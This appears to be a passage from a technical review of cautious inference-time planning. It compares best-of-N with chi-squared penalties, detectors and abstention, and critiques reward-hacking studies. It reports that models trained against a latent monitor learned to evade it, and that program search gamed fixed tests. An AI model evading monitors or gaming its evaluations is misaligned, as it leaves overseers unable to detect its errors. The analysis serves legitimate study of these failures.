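Scorers from different model families might share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against the average judgement of four models: the model being trained and three others from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K rose, then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment used a plain average, so penalising disagreement between the scorers might have delayed the fall in accuracy.

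### When the detector becomes part of the search

A pessimistic planner maximises the score minus a penalty for unfamiliarity. It can raise that total by finding a better answer or one that the detector wrongly treats as familiar. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), a detector based on feature distance flagged 99.3% of a model's unusual responses at first, but it flagged none after training took the detector into account.

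That training targeted the detector directly, which ordinary planning need not do. But selection can defeat a fixed test even if nobody intends it to. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) used language models to search for faster programs and kept those that did well on a fixed set of tests. Of 53 apparent improvements, 16 (30%) did not carry over to new conditions. One physics simulation had passed because it was faster on small grids, but it was slower on larger ones. The paper counts all 16 as gaming, but it also describes genuine improvements that showed no gain because the hardware had already reached its limit, so the true share may be lower. The other 37 were real, and one program ran up to 27 times faster under a substantially changed test.

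Using the detector only after the search makes the planner less likely to select odd answers that the detector misses. In the worked example, the planner picks the best of 100 unfiltered answers, then abstains if the detector rejects that choice. It picks an odd answer 63.4% of the time and the detector misses a tenth of these, so the planner acts on an odd answer 6.3% of the time, compared with 10.1% when the detector is inside the search. At N = 1,000, the rate is 10.0% with a final check and 65.4% with the detector inside the search.

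This limit holds at every N if the detector misses a tenth of the odd answers that the planner picks. It disappears if the planner tries its next-best answer after each rejection, because the detector is then filtering the candidates again. To keep the limit, the planner has to abstain after a rejection, which happens about 90% of the time at N = 1,000.

### Does familiarity imply reliability?

Even a detector that no planner can fool measures only whether an answer is familiar. Dai and colleagues' scorer was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and Yu and colleagues' verifiers made serious mistakes on candidates that the proposer had written.

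*Pessimism's Paradox* claims that keeping a model near familiar answers can even increase reward hacking in later training. The experiment first trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs, holding each to its starting point with a different strength β. It then trained each copy on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning, using the average of three 1.7-billion-parameter scorers as the reward. The most conservative copy, whose answers started closest to the scorers' training data, had the most reward hacking, measured at 145.8 compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the other two.

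The evidence for the increase in hacking is weak. The paper reports no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The paper still calls the result statistically significant. In the second stage, the penalty that held each copy near its new starting point also grew with β, so the experiment changed two things at once.

The measure of hacking has a more serious problem. At each point in training, the paper calculates

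gap = (current score / size of starting score) − (current accuracy / starting accuracy)

It then adds up the gap over the periods when it is positive. But the gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had usually grown more than the score, relative to their starting values. For the least conservative copy, the gap fell to about −3 million. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the first measured accuracy was most likely zero, and the formula divided by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Any correct answers later in that run would have made the gap hugely negative and added nothing to the total. The least conservative copy may therefore have a low hacking figure because of its first measurement, even if it exploited the scorers as much as the other copies did.

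The proposed cause doesn't fit the data well either. The paper argues that a stronger hold (a higher β) leaves the model with a narrower range of answers, measured by entropy. But entropy was nearly the same for all three copies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof meant to support the paper's proposition also reaches the opposite conclusion, that entropy rises or stays the same as β increases.

The conflict between distance and disagreement, described earlier, doesn't depend on the measure of hacking. From the least to the most conservative copy, the average distance from the scorers' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. These changes are small and come from only three models, but they are a reason to check a scorer's accuracy on familiar answers before trusting its scores for them.

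## What caution costs

Limiting a planner's use of unfamiliar answers also makes it miss some good ones. If the scorer rates most unfamiliar answers correctly, the limit lowers answer quality while giving little protection against scoring errors. How much the limit hurts overall therefore depends heavily on how accurate the scorer is.

### Weak scorers and strong scorers

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, their planner with a chi-squared penalty. They used about 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 512 from MATH, and about 200 college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Four open reward models scored the answers. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers, then ran both planners on 50 random samples of 8,192 answers. They picked the best penalty strength, β, for InferenceTimePessimism but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

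The GSM8K columns below give the relative change in accuracy compared with the proposer, Phi-3-Mini, without search, so +10% would take accuracy from 50% to 55%. The last two columns count the results for all 11 combinations of proposer and task tested with each scorer.

| Scorer | Cautious planner, GSM8K | Best-of-N, GSM8K | Cautious planner ahead | Best-of-N ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (weakest) | +0.87% | −5.61% | 10 | 0 |
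| Gemma-RM | +5.61% | +4.10% | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-RM | +12.03% | +12.12% | 4 | 7 |
| ArmoRM | +12.44% | +13.12% | 4 | 7 |

(One OASST comparison was a tie.) The GSM8K figures have standard errors of about 1 point, so only the OASST difference is clear. Still, caution nearly always helped with the two smaller scorers and more often hurt with the two larger ones, though many of the individual differences are small.

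With Mistral-7B as the proposer and OASST as the scorer, best-of-N lowered accuracy on MATH by 20%, while the cautious planner raised it by 10%. With the same proposer and ArmoRM as the scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy on GSM8K by 63.69% and the cautious planner raised it by 53.19%, so best-of-N gave about 7% more correct answers.

That loss is odd for a planner with a tuned β. In these experiments the planner fell back on best-of-N whenever it accepted no answer, and a small enough β would have made it choose the same answers as best-of-N. The β used for this pair was probably too large, either because the range tested didn't go low enough or because nobody tuned β separately for this pair.

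Huang and colleagues suspect that many differences were insignificant because every answer was graded as either right or wrong. Under such grading, average and uniform coverage are equal for the best policy, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect a larger gap when grading is finer, for example when whole proofs are graded as well as final answers.

This explains why best-of-N does well at a suitable N, but not why it does well at 8,192. At that N, the error term in their bound is about 90ε, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.011. Their plot of ArmoRM's scores for one representative GSM8K problem offers a better explanation. The highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, and on such a problem a larger search only makes best-of-N more likely to pick a right answer. They accept that their planner may be too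 conservative when a scorer already underrates answers by a wide margin.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of caution with weak scorers, because only the cautious planner's setting was tuned. A designer with enough labels to tune β could use them to tune N instead, and Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N then performs about as well.

### The charge of over-caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* calls the chi-squared method overly conservative in practice, because it holds back all unfamiliar answers alike, including better ones. (Adam Block is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from within.)

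The chi-squared planner sets the density ratio from the score, so a rare answer and a common one with the same score get the same ratio. Rarity itself isn't penalised, but the ceiling on the ratio limits how often the planner can choose a rare answer, even a very good one. The 2.1% limit that applied to the harmful plan earlier would also apply to a brilliant answer that the proposer writes once in 1,000 attempts.

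In the earlier variant of the worked example, if the top-scoring 1% of answers are real successes, the chi-squared planner has an expected true reward of 0.812 at β = 0.05, compared with 0.999 for best-of-500. If they are worthless, the figures are 0.753 and 0.005. Choosing a top-scoring answer over one worth 0.8 gains 0.2 in the first case and loses 0.8 in the second, so the answer worth 0.8 has the higher expected reward if the chance that the top-scoring answers are worthless is above 20%.

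The chi-squared planner has no estimate of that chance for particular answers. A detector supplies one, but the planner then relies on the detector being right. If the detector misses the scorer's worst mistakes, the planner lacks the protection that a limit on the whole distribution would have given.

*From Curiosity to Caution* compares the two methods directly on GSM8K. It reports that its feature-prediction penalty was more stable at large N than the alternatives, including chi-squared sampling and a softer form of best-of-N. Adding the penalty to these methods made them about as stable as the penalty alone.

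This doesn't settle the dispute. The paper plots the comparison without giving numbers for the chi-squared method, and doesn't say which β it used, although β determines how conservative that method is. The test also favoured the penalty, because the penalty's predictor was trained on answers to GSM8K training problems. There is no such comparison on the harder tasks, where combining the penalty with the score helped much less.

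We also can't compare figures across the two papers, because they used different weak scorers. Both scorers are called OASST, but Huang and colleagues used a version built on Pythia-1.4B, and *From Curiosity to Caution* used one built on DeBERTa. A fair test would run both methods with the same scorer on several tasks, and tune them on the same labels.

### Choosing how cautious to be

In the worked example we can calculate what a badly chosen β costs the chi-squared planner.

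| β | Chance of an odd answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100% | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 21.6% | 0.627 |
| 0.05 | 5.9% | 0.753 |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 0.776 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.631 |
| Very large | 1.0% | 0.594 |

An overly cautious planner loses at most 0.18 here, because it ends up copying the proposer, while one that isn't cautious enough can lose the whole 0.776. A designer who is unsure should therefore err toward a larger β. The range of good settings is fairly wide.

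The GSM8K results for the feature-prediction penalty show a similar asymmetry. Compared with the best weight tested, λ = 0.8, using the penalty alone lowered final accuracy by 1.2 points, while using the score alone lowered it by 9.8. But when the scorer is good, too much caution can greatly reduce performance, as Mistral-7B's results with ArmoRM show. The asymmetry in the worked example arises because the scorer's top-rated answers are all worthless.

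The designer needs labels to find out which case applies, because it can't be determined from the score. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, raising the caution parameter β lowered the average score even where it raised accuracy, so anyone choosing β to maximise the score would turn the caution off. They found that some values of β within a broad range reduced over-optimisation, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning.

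Rough tuning takes few labelled questions. A designer needs about 300 per setting for an 80% chance of detecting that 9.8-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Separating λ = 0.6 from λ = 0.8, which differed by 0.8 points, would take about 38,000 per setting, and there is little reason to pursue a difference that small. Testing both settings on the same questions would reduce these numbers.

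Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the search strength beyond which the planner moves further from the proposer without gaining true reward. Their shortcut for finding it is to test two search strengths, discard the range on the far side of the worse one, and repeat. This relies on true reward having a single peak, so it can fail when there are more, as in the earlier example with a very rare excellent answer.

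A setting that works for one task can be wrong for another. The λ that worked best on GSM8K was far too low for BIG-Bench Hard, where the score was much less reliable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a related problem in robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A verifier rated 75 candidates for safety and task success, and the planner drew one at random, favouring higher scores. The paper also calls its setting β, but a larger β means less caution there.

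In 60 cases, each run ten times under a simulated error called output noise, the cautious setting β = 2 gave 45.8% safe completions and 8.2% safety violations. Always taking the top candidate gave 44.5% and 9.8%. Caution did not reduce safe completions in this test, but the differences are only about 8 more safe completions and 10 fewer violations in 600 runs, which could be chance. No single β was best for both measures under every type of error, so a designer would need to know how the verifier fails before choosing one.

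### Acting less often to make fewer mistakes

A planner that abstains in doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes when it acts, but it also does less work. We can describe this trade-off by the share of cases in which the planner acts and its error rate in those cases.

Liu and colleagues require a system to answer a minimum share of questions while making few errors. They define a frontier as the largest share of questions a system can answer at each permitted error rate. This frontier helps explain why their method certified no threshold on NewsQA, where they later estimated that it lay below the required share at every combination they tested. If that estimate can be trusted, the failure to certify a threshold reflected a real shortage of reliable answers, not just a cautious method.

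Working closer to the frontier also takes more data. In the simulations, the number of labelled examples needed grew roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the frontier, so halving that distance takes about four times as many labels.

Khosravi and Huo report that the specialist models in their study fail 5 to 34% of the time. A model that is wrong 34% of the time is right 66% of the time. The hospital in their example allows at most 5% of the answers it releases to be wrong, so at least 95% must be correct. Even with a perfect filter, it could release at most 0.66/0.95, or 69%, of that model's answers. A real filter has to withhold more, because it also rejects some correct answers.

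The method uses the most permissive threshold it has certified so far, so it also withholds some acceptable answers while more permissive thresholds await certification. The wait grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the gap between the error limit and a threshold's true error rate. With a 5% limit, a threshold with a true error rate of 4% takes about four times as long to certify as one with 3%, if both release the same share of answers. If conditions remain stable, each threshold needs to be certified only once.

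Rho and Lee's film-review experiment shows the same trade for best-of-N. Their stricter version gave up roughly 500 acceptable continuations to avoid 147 bad ones. The change was therefore worthwhile only if accepting a bad continuation costs more than about 3.4 times as much as rejecting a good one. (The ratio is approximate, because the exact counts are uncertain.)

A stronger search can worsen both numbers at once. The detector from the previous section catches 90% of odd answers and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary ones. Suppose the planner picks the best of N unfiltered answers and abstains if the detector rejects its choice.

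| N | Share of cases acted on | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.8% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 72.9% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 41.1% | 15.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | almost 100% |

At N = 1,000, most of the planner's choices are odd, so the detector rejects most of them, and almost all the choices it accepts are odd ones it missed. Here the designer should reduce N before trying a tighter detector, because a smaller N improves both columns.

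### What a refusal and a mistake are worth

The designer can't choose a balance from the two numbers alone, because the choice also depends on the consequences of abstaining and of making a mistake. The table below gives the expected value of three policies in the worked example. One always acts on the best of 100 answers, another abstains if the detector rejects that answer, and the last always takes the fallback. An odd answer is worth either 0, as before, or −10, as it might be if it broke something.

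| Odd answer | Fallback | Always act | Check, then act or abstain | Always take the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.278 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.594 | 0.293 | 0.628 | 0.594 |
| −10 | 0 | −6.05 | −0.36 | 0.000 |
| −10 | 0.594 | −6.05 | −0.01 | 0.594 |

If the fallback is worthless and mistakes are harmless, checking answers with the detector only throws away good ones. If the fallback is decent, the same detector is worth using. If mistakes are very harmful, the detector lets too many through, and the designer does best not to use this planner at all, unless the search is smaller. In the last row, checking the best of 5 answers gives 0.717, which is better than the fallback.

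How much harm a mistake does often depends on whether it can be undone. The robot in the example for Chow's rule could accept a risk of just under 1%, because the loss from breaking its arm was 99 times the gain from a successful movement. That loss is reasonable if repairing the arm takes as long as about 100 movements. If the damage is permanent and the robot would otherwise have made 10,000 more useful movements, the risk it can accept falls to about 0.01%. At a 1% risk per movement, the robot would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 movements undamaged.

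An average error rate is a reasonable target for mistakes that somebody can correct, such as a bad draft of an email. Khosravi and Huo reject that target for the hospital because later good answers cannot undo an incident.

Refusing to act can be irreversible too. A planner that declines to draft an email can try again after someone has labelled more examples, but a clinical assistant that withholds a correct dosage warning may not be able to give it later. When the clinical assistant abstains, it therefore has to pass the case to a person who can answer in time.
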